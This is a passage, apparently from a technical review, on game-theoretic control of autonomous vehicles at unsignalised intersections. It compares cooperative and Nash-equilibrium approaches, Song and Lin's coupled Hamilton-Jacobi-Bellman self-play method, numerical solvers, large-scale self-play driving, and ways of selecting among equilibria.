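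It is uncertain under what conditions the dilemma occurs. Zhang and Zhang find it at all densities between 0.0625 and 0.67, but not when cars can move only one cell per step. The published version, *Dilemma game in a cellular automaton model with a non-signalized intersection* (2012), reports it only in the less dense of the two congested phases between free flow and jam. It also reports a dilemma when the top speed is one cell per step.

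Abramson, Semeshenko and Iglesias (2013), in *Cooperation and Defection at the Crossroads*, raise the more basic objection that the model penalises only drivers who yield. In the model, two drivers never push in at once, so pushing in never causes a crash and is always the better choice. The model therefore assumes that drivers gain by defecting, which Song and Lin's argument needs to establish.

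In their own model, Abramson and colleagues allowed every combination of behaviour. The only rule was to yield to cars from the right, and they varied the share of drivers who obeyed it (cooperators) or ignored it (defectors). If a defector from the left met a cooperator from the right, both could lose speed. Two defectors could crash and block the crossing for an extra time step.

Crashes became rarer as more drivers obeyed, and stopped when everyone did. Total flow was highest with a mixture of cooperators and defectors at low and medium densities, and with nobody obeying at high densities. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which states that cooperation maximises flow. Abramson and colleagues explain that in dense traffic, strict priority to the right can completely stop traffic on the yielding street. They recommend that drivers take turns instead.

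At high densities the rule itself was inefficient, so these results do not show defectors spoiling an efficient plan. The gain in flow from defectors is also probably overstated, since a real crash would close the junction for much longer than one time step. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2014), in *Characteristics of traffic flow at a non-signalized intersection*, found a similar trade-off, in which defectors increased the junction's capacity but made it less safe. In their model, a cooperator can become a defector after waiting too long, with the threshold varying at random. A plan that repeatedly makes the same drivers wait could lose their cooperation in this way.

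### Does ignoring priority pay?

A defector may increase the total flow and still lose time. *Imitation dynamics in a game of traffic* (Paissan and Abramson, 2013) simulates a city grid where drivers must yield to the right. The table gives the number of time steps each driver needs to cross when two meet.

| Driver from the left | Driver from the right | Cost to left driver | Cost to right driver |
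|---|---|---|---|
| obeys | obeys | 2 | 1 |
| obeys | ignores the rule | 2 | 1 |
| ignores the rule | obeys | 3 | 3 |
| ignores the rule | ignores the rule | 100 | 100 |

With these costs, no driver gains by ignoring the rule. A driver from the left needs 2 steps if they yield, and 3 or 100 if they don't. If the other driver yields, a driver from the right needs 1 step whether or not they follow the rule. If the other driver doesn't yield, the driver from the right does better by following it. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for everyone to follow the rule, and this also has the lowest social cost.

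In the simulation in *Drivers' skills and behavior vs. traffic at intersections* (Szajowski and Włodarczyk, 2021), cooperators were faster than defectors on average at every traffic density. This remained true in a network of 16 junctions when the penalty for a crash was halved to 50 steps. Defectors did travel faster when most other drivers cooperated than when most did not, at least at intermediate densities. In heavy traffic, however, a small share of defectors improved the overall flow.

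Paissan and Abramson then let drivers copy the behaviour they encountered. Whatever the starting mix, about 56% ended up cooperating by obeying the rule, and 44% defecting by ignoring it. Defection survived partly because drivers who yielded could not tell whether the other driver was a cooperator, so they counted each such encounter as half cooperation and half defection.

If drivers meet at random and are equally likely to come from either side, a defector at that mix loses about 45 steps per encounter on average, and a cooperator about 2. Nearly half the drivers therefore broke a rule they would have done better to keep. They did not carry out the efficient plan, but they were not playing a Nash equilibrium either. So even if real drivers often ignore priority, a Nash equilibrium isn't necessarily the more realistic target.

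### Replies from the cooperative side

Supporters of cooperative control can accept that self-interest causes problems and still pursue efficient plans. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes the dilemma that arises when every vehicle protects its own progress at a merge or intersection. It concludes that cooperative driving needs rewards, constraints or protocols.

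One objection is that driving software can be made to comply, so it is wrong to assume that nothing compels drivers. Cars that always obeyed might also influence human drivers. In Szajowski and Włodarczyk's version of the imitation model, the share of defectors settled at a lower level when 10% of drivers always obeyed, and lower still when 30% did.

But cars would run compliant software only if someone wanted it, and a carmaker could attract customers by selling software that cuts in ahead of other cars. Even a car that follows every instruction might gain by misreporting its arrival time. And in mixed traffic, Pazos's simulation suggests that a few human drivers could be enough to cause gridlock.

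Another reply is that vehicles in a fleet don't each have their own objective, because the company that owns them cares about their combined delay. If one company owned both cars in the junction-blocking game, it would hold both back, because entering saves one car 2 minutes but delays the other by 5. A company that owned only part of the traffic would hold back if it owned more than 40% of the cars it would otherwise block. Below that share, entering would save it more time than its other cars would lose.

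Competing fleets might still sustain an efficient outcome if they meet repeatedly. *When Competition Helps* (2025) analyses fleets that choose between routes, where too many cars on the faster road slow everyone down. Each fleet's planner starts with the socially optimal split. If one planner sends too many cars down the faster road, the others route more selfishly for several rounds, long enough that the first planner gains nothing by deviating. The strategy needs several planners, and it cannot meet all the study's conditions if one controls too much of the traffic. The threat of retaliation also works better between companies whose cars meet every day than between two strangers who meet once.

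A third reply, also directed at the premise that nothing compels drivers, is that the law does. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), in force since 1977, aims to make roads safer through uniform traffic rules. Many jurisdictions forbid drivers to enter a junction that they can't clear, and Britain introduced yellow box markings for this purpose in 1967. In the junction-blocking game, a fine works if its expected cost outweighs the 2 minutes that a driver saves by entering. If the police catch one blocker in 50, the fine has to be worse for the driver than 100 minutes of delay.

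Some traffic rules need less policing because cars have no reason to abandon them once they all follow them. *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems* describes a method for computing such rules. In simulations of two crossing roads, the method found such rules in every run under some settings. An efficient plan need not leave anyone with a reason to deviate, as the crossing game also shows.

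Some researchers reject the premise that drivers have separate objectives, even when the drivers are human. *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users* reports that Siebinga and colleagues assume interacting road users share a goal. The paper nevertheless defends non-cooperative game theory, arguing that it has long explained how cooperation emerges. Both drivers at a crossing want to avoid a collision, but this shared aim doesn't determine which of them should wait.

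Drivers also may not have the preferences that a prisoner's dilemma requires. *The Prisoner's Dilemma and City-Centre Traffic* reports a survey of 587 car owners in Oxford, who chose between traffic versions of the game's four outcomes. Only 2% had all the preferences that fit the dilemma. The survey was about congestion and pollution in the city centre, so its respondents might still have entered a blocked junction to save two minutes.

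## How is a Nash-equilibrium driving strategy computed?

When each vehicle has only a few options, a computer can find the Nash equilibria by checking every combination of actions and keeping those in which no vehicle would gain by switching alone, as in the two-car table. But real cars vary their speed and steering continuously over many seconds, which gives far too many combinations to check. So researchers also use numerical solvers, and neural networks that learn by driving among copies of themselves.

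### Small matrix games

Elhenawy and colleagues (2015) based an early controller on the game of chicken. Vehicles send their speeds and locations to a central agent at the intersection, and the algorithm assumes that they obey the Nash equilibrium of the game. In simulation, it cut travel time by an average of 49% and delay by 89% compared with an all-way stop. Both figures reflect the same saving, but the percentage is higher for delay because delay is only the part of travel time lost to slowing and waiting. The all-way stop is a weak baseline, as it was for the controller of Rakha and colleagues.

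At a Nash equilibrium, no vehicle can do better by being the only one to disobey its instruction, but this holds only for the costs in the algorithm's table. A driver in more of a hurry than those costs reflect might still do better by ignoring the instruction.

Song and Lin write that this work introduced game theory to intersection control, but their own reference list includes a 2010 game model of an unsignalised intersection, and the review by Qin and colleagues covers 88 articles going back to 2005. Elhenawy and colleagues used a Nash equilibrium in 2015, before the Pareto-optimal controllers of 2016 and 2018 for which Song and Lin present Nash control as a remedy.

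Song and Lin refer to a Nash-equilibrium model by Cheng and colleagues (2019) as a remedy, but they say it controls only acceleration, so cars stay on fixed paths and can't steer around each other. They also object that controllers of this type are usually limited to a short list of accelerations, such as 0, ±1 and ±2 metres per second squared, whereas a real car can also accelerate at any value in between.

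A short list makes the search fast. The Nash controller that Kataria and colleagues ran on small physical cars never took more than 0.21 of the 10 milliseconds available for each decision. It compares the combinations using a potential function, a single score whose lowest value is always at an equilibrium. But each extra car multiplies the number of combinations. If each car can choose from five accelerations, two cars have 25 combinations, four have 625 and ten have almost 10 million.

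Another weakness is that many matrix games cover only one moment. Lin and Tian summarise a 2018 model in which two drivers repeatedly choose accelerations and play a Nash equilibrium at each step. These equilibria together may not form an equilibrium for the whole crossing, because a driver might do better by accepting a worse outcome at one step for a better position later.

### Solving for best replies

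If the options are continuous, calculus can replace the list. In the earlier timing example, two cars would reach a crossing point together and want to be 2 seconds apart. Car A shifts its arrival by a seconds and car B by b seconds, and A's cost is

a² + (2 − a − b)².

The first term is the discomfort of changing speed, and the second is the penalty for a short gap. A's cost is lowest where its slope with respect to a is zero, which gives a = 1 − b/2. Similarly, B's best reply is b = 1 − a/2. Each equation contains the other car's choice, so the two must be solved together. The solution is a = b = 2/3, the equilibrium of about 0.67 seconds.

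A computer can also find the equilibrium by having the cars take turns choosing their best reply to each other. If B starts with no shift, A's best reply is 1 second. B then replies with 0.5, A with 0.75, B with 0.625, and so on towards 0.67. *ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021) describes this method, iterated best response, as easy to interpret and reasonably good at handling extra players. But its convergence is poorly understood, and the corrections could grow instead of shrinking if each car overreacted to the other's last move. In a real driving problem, each reply also requires optimising a whole trajectory.

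### Song and Lin's model of the cars

Song and Lin apply the same principle to whole crossings. They describe each car by seven numbers: its two map coordinates, its distance from the planned path, its heading error, its forward and sideways speeds, and its turning rate. The state of a two-car game therefore has 14 numbers. Each car controls its acceleration and the angle of its front wheels. Equations of motion for a 1,500-kilogram car, including the sideways forces on its tyres, give the state 0.05 seconds later.

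At each step, a car's cost is the sum of six terms, where c₁ to c₆ are weights chosen by the designer.

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| c₁d² | distance d from the planned path |
| c₂α² | angle α between the car's heading and the path |
| c₃(v − v₀)² | difference between forward speed v and desired speed v₀ |
| c₄ max(0, 5² − D²) | a distance D to another vehicle of less than 5 metres |
| c₅δ² | steering angle δ |
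| c₆a² | acceleration or braking a |

Song and Lin call this sum a reward, but their cars minimise it.

The safety term appears to contain a mistake. In the published formula, D is the distance to the farthest other vehicle, where one would expect the nearest. If one car were 2 metres away and another 30 metres away, the formula would give a penalty of zero, while using the nearest car would give a penalty of 21 times the safety weight. The choice makes no difference with two cars, because each has only one other car to measure, but it matters in the four-car experiment. The mistake may be a misprint that isn't in the program itself.

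### One equation for each vehicle

A car that minimised only its cost at the current step would brake too late, so Song and Lin give each car a value function, Vᵢ(x). This is the total cost that car i will pay from state x onwards if it drives as well as it can, given how the others drive. It satisfies

Vᵢ(x) = min over uᵢ of [rᵢ(x, u₁, …, uₙ) + Vᵢ(x′)],

where rᵢ is the cost of the current step, uᵢ stands for car i's controls, and x′ is the next state. For example, if the best possible total is 10 and the current step costs 1, the total from the next state must be 9.

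The minimum is over car i's own controls only, so the solution is a Nash equilibrium. A Pareto-optimal controller would instead choose all the cars' controls together to minimise a joint cost.

Song and Lin derive a formula for the controls in a simplified case in which the cars can only steer. There, the next state is

x′ = f(x) + g₁(x)u₁ + … + gₙ(x)uₙ,

so each car's control has an effect proportional to its size. The step cost is Qᵢ(x) + uᵢᵀRᵢuᵢ, where Qᵢ covers everything except control effort and Rᵢ holds the weight on that effort. Setting the slope of the bracket to zero gives

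uᵢ = −½ Rᵢ⁻¹ gᵢ(x)ᵀ ∇Vᵢ(x′).

Here ∇Vᵢ measures how car i's future cost changes with each number in the state, and gᵢ measures how its steering changes those numbers. The car therefore steers in the direction that lowers its future cost and steers less when the weight on effort is high.

Putting these controls back into the first equation gives

Vᵢ(x) = Qᵢ(x) + uᵢᵀRᵢuᵢ + Vᵢ(x′), for every car i.

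These are the coupled Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations. The name usually refers to the continuous-time version, but Song and Lin use it for discrete time steps. The equations are coupled because the next state depends on every car's controls, which depend on that car's own value function. Changing one car's value function therefore changes the equations for all the others, just as A's best reply changed with B's in the timing example.

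The version in Song and Lin's paper sums the control effort of all the cars, although their cost formula for each car includes only that car's own effort. This shouldn't affect the experiments, because the training procedure uses the cost formula.

A zero slope is necessary for a minimum in this setting, but it doesn't guarantee one. Suppose a car is heading straight for an obstacle and could avoid it equally well by turning left or right. Going straight is the worst choice, but its slope can be zero because a tiny turn in either direction changes the cost by the same amount. A method that only looks for zero slopes can also stop at a choice that is better than slightly different ones but worse than a very different one, such as letting the other car go first.

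### Training the networks

In very simple problems, it is possible to solve the coupled equations exactly. For cars with realistic motion, Song and Lin approximate the solution with a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trying actions and measuring their cost. Each car has two neural networks. One, the critic, estimates the value function, and the other, the actor, chooses the acceleration and steering. Training repeats the following steps:

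1. The cars drive through the intersection using their current actors, and the program stores the states they pass through.
2. It picks a random batch of stored states, which stops the networks from learning only from the most recent drive.
3. For each state, it calculates every car's controls and cost, and uses the equations of motion to find the next state.
4. It adjusts each critic to reduce (rᵢ + Vᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x))², the squared gap between the two sides of the value equation.
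5. It adjusts each actor to reduce rᵢ + Vᵢ(x′), the cost of the current step plus the critic's estimate of all later costs.

Training ends when the networks stop changing. Song and Lin cite proofs that similar methods converge when the controls have proportional effects and the cost is quadratic (made up of squares and products). Their safety term already makes the cost non-quadratic, and controlling acceleration as well as steering makes the controls' effects non-proportional. They acknowledge having no convergence proof for the full model and rely on experiments to show that training converges.

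### Sharing one network

If each car has its own pair of networks, the number of weights to train grows with the number of cars. For larger groups, Song and Lin use self-play, in which all the cars share one actor and one critic and the program learns by driving among copies of itself. They rewrite the state from each car's point of view, so the network receives five numbers about its own car and four about each of the others. With four cars, that makes 17 inputs instead of 28.

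Every vehicle also has the same cost weights, so a hurried driver and a patient one, or a car and a loaded lorry, would have the same priorities. This is surprising because the designers justify the method by saying that drivers pursue their own objectives. They list adapting the weights to driving styles as future work.

Sharing also makes it unclear whether training leads to a Nash equilibrium at all. Suppose the two cars in the timing example share a network that outputs the same shift, a, for both. If each update treats the other car's shift as fixed, training settles at 0.67 seconds, the equilibrium. But if the update allows for the fact that a change to the network changes both cars, it minimises

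a² + (2 − 2a)²

and settles at 0.8 seconds, which is the social optimum.

Song and Lin don't specify which kind of update they use. Read literally, their formula is the second kind, because all the cars' actions depend on the shared weights it adjusts. If the program follows the formula, the four cars learn to cooperate, and the experiment tests something closer to the target that Song and Lin reject.

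### Three experiments

Song and Lin tested the method in three simulations. In the first, two cars approached on crossing paths at a constant 5 metres per second and could control only their steering. They started about 100 metres from the crossing, one 10 metres and the other 5 metres off its planned path. The car due to arrive slightly later turned right to let the other pass, and the cars stayed at least 7.5 metres apart.

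In the second case, the cars could also accelerate and brake. They started at 5.5 and 4.5 metres per second and passed 5.2 metres apart, just outside the 5-metre threshold. The cost formula favours this result because a gap wider than the threshold doesn't lower the cost further. Being able to change speed also kept the cars closer to the planned path at the crossing, about 3 metres away instead of about 10.

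These figures look less safe on a real street. Lanes are a little over 3 metres wide, so a 10-metre detour takes a car about three lanes sideways, and the cost formula doesn't include the edge of the road. The 5.2 metres is probably measured between the cars' centres, so the gap between their bodies would have been smaller.

The third simulation used the shared network to control four cars, which started up to 25 metres from their paths at speeds of 0 to 7 metres per second. The cars returned to their paths, and some overtook or passed others at the intersection, although Song and Lin had not programmed any rules for this. Song and Lin report the cars' paths, speeds and costs, but not how close the cars came to each other, which would have helped to show whether the odd safety term was only a misprint.

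Song and Lin conclude that the strategies "drive perfectly", but three demonstrations can't establish that. They report no collision rate over a range of starting positions, and they don't check whether the strategies form an equilibrium. One could check this by freezing one car's network, retraining the other's from scratch, and measuring whether the retrained car's cost falls, which it couldn't do at an equilibrium.

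### Numerical solvers

A solver calculates an equilibrium for the situation in front of the car, without training a network in advance. One approach starts with a rough guess at every car's trajectory. It replaces the equations of motion with linear approximations and the costs with quadratic ones, which produces a game that a computer can solve quickly. The solution becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the trajectories stop changing.

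Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) developed a version of this iterated quadratic method. Song and Lin object that it requires motion to be convertible into a linear form, which they consider unrealistic for complex driving. Le Cleac'h and colleagues object that such methods usually turn collision avoidance into a large penalty, so the solver has to trade safety against efficiency, and that very large penalties can make the calculation unstable. Song and Lin's own safety term is also a penalty, and if its weight is low enough, a hurried car's best strategy could be to pass too close.

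*ALGAMES*, the solver of Le Cleac'h and colleagues, treats the safe distance as a limit that every solution must satisfy. One car's choice therefore determines which choices are open to the others, so the solution is a *generalised* Nash equilibrium, in which no car can lower its own cost by switching to another trajectory that respects the shared limits.

The solver looks for trajectories that satisfy every car's zero-slope conditions and the equations of motion at once. It uses a form of Newton's method, which approximates the equations by straight lines, solves the approximation, and repeats from that solution. To enforce the limits, it adds a penalty for violations and adjusts the penalty until the trajectories comply. As with Song and Lin's conditions, meeting the zero-slope conditions doesn't guarantee that each car's trajectory is its best.

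*ALGAMES* took 90 milliseconds to find an equilibrium for three cars merging on a motorway, about a third of the time an iterated quadratic solver took. A version that replans as the cars move ran more than 60 times a second. Song and Lin argue that such solvers become too slow for real-time control when there are many cars. That may be true for large groups, but they cite the 2019 version of *ALGAMES*, which already ran at that rate, and they give no computing times for their own method. Le Cleac'h and colleagues report that the amount of computation grows polynomially with the number of players, much more slowly than it does for a matrix game.

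The two methods also compute different kinds of strategy. *ALGAMES* finds a schedule of controls for each car that is its best reply if the others keep to their schedules whatever happens. Song and Lin's network gives a rule that responds to the current state, so each car can allow for the others' reactions. Replanning many times a second lets a schedule-based controller respond to the current state too, but each new plan still assumes the others will follow fixed schedules. However, a solver can use new cost weights immediately, while a network like Song and Lin's needs retraining.

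*Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of solutions that are better only than nearby alternatives. Its method searches the possible actions of all the vehicles, and a second, smaller search discards any trajectory that a vehicle would benefit from abandoning. The paper proves that the method is correct for general vehicle motion. But the method takes seconds on ordinary hardware, during which a car might be moving at 10 metres per second, so it is better suited to checking faster methods than to steering through a crossing.

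### From simulation to a full-size car

Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, tested a Nash planner in a full-size car. An automated Renault Zoé met a human-driven car at an unsignalised intersection on a closed track in France, where both were turning left from opposite directions. Their planner scores every pair of trajectories by a formula that would also have been useful to Song and Lin:

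J = (the most the automated car could save by switching alone) + (the most the other car could save by switching alone).

At an equilibrium, J is zero. In the equal two-car game, for example, if both cars yield, each could save 6 seconds by going instead, so J is 12. If one goes and the other yields, neither can save time by changing its choice, so J is 0.

The planner uses particle swarm optimisation to find a low score. It starts with candidate pairs of trajectories, then repeatedly moves each candidate towards the best pair it has reached and the best pair any candidate has reached. This method doesn't require the slope of the cost function, so it can handle costs with sudden jumps. With 160 trajectories per car, the search took 49 milliseconds on average, and the resulting J was zero.

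However, the planner estimates each car's possible saving from a random sample of alternatives. A score of zero therefore means that no sampled alternative was better, though an untested one might be. A larger sample makes the check stricter but takes longer.

In one track run, the human driver went first, and the Zoé slowed to about 2 metres per second and crossed behind without stopping. In the other, the human-driven car was still some distance away, so the Zoé turned first. These runs show that the planner works with real sensors and a real driver, but in both, the order of passage was fairly clear before the cars met. The method handles only two vehicles so far, because each extra one adds trajectories to search and collisions to rule out.

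Shu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Making in Urban Traffic*, ran a Nash planner on a full-size shuttle bus and included other types of road user. Their system first identifies the people and vehicles whose paths could cross the bus's, and gives each a number between −1 and 1 for its right of way. Pedestrians and cyclists on the road get 1, while two vehicles at a give-way sign might get −0.05 and 0.05. These numbers affect the planner's predictions of each participant's behaviour when it solves the game. Shu and colleagues report that the bus interacted safely with surrounding traffic while following the rules.

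### Self-play on a large scale

Recent self-play systems train on far more traffic than Song and Lin's four cars. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network at Apple on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. The network controls every road user in their simulator, Gigaflow, which puts up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in each world. A full training run took less than ten days on one eight-processor machine and, at the quoted price of under $5 per million kilometres, would cost less than $8,000.

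In Gigaflow, all road users share one network, but each is given random weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, obeying signals and driving smoothly. The network receives only the weights of the road user it is controlling. It therefore learns a range of driving styles and has to cope with neighbours that may be cautious or reckless. Road users need not have identical costs, as they must in Song and Lin's version, and a designer can later change a car's style without retraining.

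The training method also credits each action based only on the outcome for the road user that took it, so the updates push towards self-interested driving even though all road users share one network. When training stops improving, no small change to the network helps a driver much in the kind of traffic it was trained in. This makes the result a candidate equilibrium but doesn't prove that it is one, because a very different way of driving might still do better.

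During training, the cars learned to get through uncontrolled intersections, merge in turn and sometimes clear gridlock. In a long simulation with every driver set to prioritise safety, the cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the simulated cars met only copies of themselves. The network also outperformed earlier specialised systems on three standard driving tests, one of which used scenarios from recorded traffic in American cities.

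All of this took place in simulation, where the network received other vehicles' positions and speeds directly, with some noise and missing information. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) moves closer to a real car by training the network from images. The network drives and learns from an expert's corrections instead of through reinforcement learning, because this requires less simulated experience.

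### When copies agree with each other but not with other drivers

Self-play became famous through games such as Go, which Song and Lin cite as a precedent. Go is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain result against any opponent. Driving offers no such guarantee, since both drivers lose in a crash. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most of self-play's successes have been in zero-sum games, whereas driving probably isn't one. A strategy that works perfectly with copies of itself may therefore fail with a driver who expects something else.

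In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe an example from their attempt to build a system like Gigaflow for the Estonian city of Tartu. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line, timed so that the cars would collide if neither changed speed. No cars collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road yielded to the one that should have waited.

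Hiding the give-way lines from the network changed which car yielded in only one encounter, so the cars were evidently using other cues. Sisask and colleagues had left crossing the lines unpenalised so that cars wouldn't stop when the road was clear. Without that penalty, either car going first could be an equilibrium, and the cars had no incentive to settle on the legal order.

The network did worse among cars controlled by other software. On one type of route, it would pull out to overtake and meet an oncoming car, and both would stop, neither making room. In two other cases, it crashed after failing to yield at a four-way stop. Sisask and colleagues conclude that it relied too much on other drivers' cooperation. Their network was about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had trained on 57 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500, so some of these faults might disappear with more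 training. Its failure to give way probably wouldn't, unless the costs changed too.

Human driving data can help the network learn what other drivers expect. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a second network by self-play, with a penalty for choosing actions to which the first network assigned a low probability. When driving among recorded human drivers, the second network was at fault for a collision in 0.7% of scenarios, compared with 2.1% for a network trained without the human data. The recorded drivers couldn't react to the network's car, so the test measures how well the network fits in with human habits but not how people would respond to it.

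The penalty also changes the game, because a car is now penalized for unusual driving as well as for crashing or missing its destination. If training reaches an equilibrium, it is an equilibrium of this changed game, and a car scored only on avoiding crashes and reaching its destination might still do better by departing from human habits.

Researchers disagree about whether this drawback is acceptable. *SPACeR* (2025) keeps self-play close to a large model of human driving, arguing that cars trained only to maximise rewards may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. *TerraZero* (2026) trains without human demonstrations and argues that imitation ties the cars to recorded behaviour, while self-play could explore beyond it.

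## If there are several equilibria, who goes first?

The crossing game has two equilibria without random choice: A goes and B yields, or B goes and A yields. Telling both cars to "play the Nash equilibrium" therefore doesn't settle which one should go. If each car's software picks the equilibrium that favors its own car, both go and each loses 100 seconds in a collision. If each picks the one that favors the other car, both yield and each loses 6 seconds. In both cases, the two cars are following different equilibria. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* warns of the same problem in its own crossing game, where the vehicles' actions might not form an equilibrium when there are several.

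Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. Two cars' solvers can return different equilibria if they start from different guesses, and networks trained separately can learn different crossing orders, so better computation doesn't solve the problem. Choosing the equilibrium with the lowest social cost works for the car and the lorry, provided both vehicles know how much each loses by waiting. But for two identical cars the social cost is 4 seconds whichever goes first, so they need something else to tell them apart.

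### Leaving the order to chance

The game's third equilibrium, in which each car goes with probability 1/17, treats the cars alike. The possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Probability | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| both yield | 256/289 (88.6%) | 6 | 6 |
| A goes, B yields | 16/289 (5.5%) | 0 | 4 |
| B goes, A yields | 16/289 (5.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| both go | 1/289 (0.3%) | 100 | 100 |

Each car's average loss is the 5.9 seconds found earlier, whereas a car that always had to give way would lose only 4.

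Using a more realistic loss for a crash doesn't help much. If a collision counts as a loss of 10,000 seconds, each car goes about once in 1,667 encounters, and the cars collide about once in 2.8 million. But they nearly always both stop, so the average loss rises to almost 6 seconds.

With the lorry, the car now goes with probability 2/17 and the lorry with probability 1/17, although the lorry loses more by waiting. Each vehicle's probability has to keep the other indifferent between going and yielding. Since the lorry gains more by avoiding a wait, it is indifferent only if the risk of meeting the car is higher.

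Random choice is more useful once every vehicle has stopped. In the model of Li and colleagues, when all the vehicles in conflict have stopped, each has some probability of edging forward. In one simulation, eight vehicles reached an intersection together and all stopped. One then edged forward and crossed, and the others followed in clockwise order. However, most of the collisions in their wider tests happened when two or more vehicles edged forward at once.

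### Priority rules and mistaken beliefs

A priority rule gives the vehicles different roles before they meet. If both drivers know that B must give way, B expects A to go, so B's best reply is to yield. A expects B to yield and goes. Neither gains by breaking the rule alone.

*A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (2017) applies the same idea to racing cars. The players agree beforehand on "rules of the road", under which they play whichever equilibrium is best for the leader, so they must also agree on who the leader is.

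*Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (Pruekprasert, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) simulates vehicles that disagree about priority. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle ranks all the vehicles and computes an equilibrium in which they choose their accelerations in that order, each anticipating the replies of those ranked below it. A lower-ranked vehicle incurs a penalty for coming within 25 metres of a vehicle on a conflicting path. The top-ranked vehicle ignores the others until they are within half a metre.

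Law-abiding vehicles use Japanese priority rules, which favour vehicles already in the intersection, then those on the left, then those clearly closer to the intersection. "Demonic" vehicles always rank themselves first. "Intermediate" vehicles initially rank themselves first but change the ranking if the others don't behave as expected. "Irrational" vehicles accelerate and brake at random.

Law-abiding and intermediate vehicles correct their rankings by trying every possible ranking and finding the one whose predictions best match how the other vehicles have just moved. If the new ranking would make a vehicle drive more aggressively, the vehicle adopts it with a probability of only 25%, as a precaution.

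The table shows results for vehicles that were already moving at the start, with 1,000 runs of each case. Congestion means at least two vehicles on conflicting paths were inside the intersection at once.

| Vehicles | Runs with a collision | Runs with congestion | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| four law-abiding | 0% | 0.5% | 5.5 s |
| three law-abiding, one demonic | 0% | 1.4% | 5.1 s |
| four intermediate | 0% | 9.4% | 5.6 s |
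| three intermediate, one irrational | 1.1% | 14.3% | 7.6 s |

One vehicle that always claimed priority caused no collisions, because the other three noticed and let it through. It also reduced the average time, partly because it started at a higher speed, but there was still a smaller reduction when all the vehicles started from rest. Pruekprasert and colleagues suggest that this vehicle made the decision easier, since the others had to let it go first.

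The simulations never included two demonic vehicles. Each would expect the other to yield, and neither would revise its ranking, so only braking at the last half-metre could prevent a crash. The vehicles could also brake impossibly hard, at 50 metres per second squared (about five times the acceleration of gravity), which let them stop from the speed limit in less than 3 metres. A real car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, would need about 17 metres. The collision rates are therefore probably too low, especially for vehicles that discover their mistake late.

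### Leaders and followers

In a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, one player commits to an action and the other replies. Suppose A leads in the two-car game. If A goes, B's best reply is to yield, and A loses nothing. If A yields, B goes, and A loses 4 seconds. A therefore goes, which selects one of the two Nash equilibria.

When the cars can choose from a continuous range, the leader may do better than at any Nash equilibrium. In the earlier timing example, two cars want to be 2 seconds apart, and each pays for changing its arrival time and for any shortfall in the gap. B's best reply to a shift of a seconds by A is 1 − a/2. A leader takes this into account and minimises

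a² + (1 − a/2)²,

which gives a shift of 0.4 seconds for A and 0.8 for B.

| Solution | A's shift | B's shift | Gap | Cost to A | Cost to B | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.67 s | 0.67 s | 1.33 s | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| A leads | 0.4 s | 0.8 s | 1.2 s | 0.80 | 1.28 | 2.08 |
| social optimum | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.6 s | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

A gains by leaving more of the adjustment to B, but B loses more than A gains, and the gap shrinks. The result isn't a Nash equilibrium, because once B has chosen 0.8 seconds, A would do better with 0.6. This outcome depends on A being unable to change its choice.

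This advantage can make leaders drive badly. Le Cleac'h and colleagues note that if each car's cost depends only on its own movement and the cars commit to fixed schedules, the leader-follower solution becomes trivial, and the leader can drive almost as if it were alone and leave the follower to avoid it. They found that Nash equilibria produced more natural behaviour, and consider them better suited to encounters where neither vehicle has a special role.

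#### Choosing the leader

Li and colleagues assign the roles separately for each pair of vehicles. If both vehicles are in the intersection, the one closer to its exit leads. Otherwise, the one closer to the entrance leads. If the distances are too similar to tell apart, the vehicle on the right leads. If that doesn't settle it, a vehicle going straight leads one that is turning.

The follower here differs from the usual one because drivers take time to react. It can't see the leader's latest action before choosing its own, so it picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the two-car table, it could lose 100 seconds by going but at most 6 by yielding, so it yields. The leader expects this and goes. With more than two vehicles, each one applies the same rule to the worst result across all its pairings.

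The rules can still fail to produce an overall leader. If four cars arrive together from four directions, each has another car on its right, and they all wait. Two cars will also wait if both act as followers, which is slow but safer than both acting as leaders.

Li and colleagues tested the model on randomly generated intersections, with 100 runs for each combination of roads and vehicles. Runs with two or four vehicles at three- and four-way intersections had no collisions or lasting standstills. The success rate fell to 84% with ten vehicles at a five-way intersection. With six vehicles at a four-way intersection, about 3% of runs failed, compared with almost half under an earlier model in which vehicles could only stop or go. The improvement can't be credited to leadership alone, because the newer model also gives vehicles a range of accelerations and a way out of standstills.

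#### Nash and Stackelberg solutions compared

Hang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, solved the same crossings both ways. They use a differential game, in which equations describe how the vehicles' positions and speeds change continuously as the players act. Each vehicle's cost at any moment is

J = (1 − κ) × safety cost + κ × efficiency cost,

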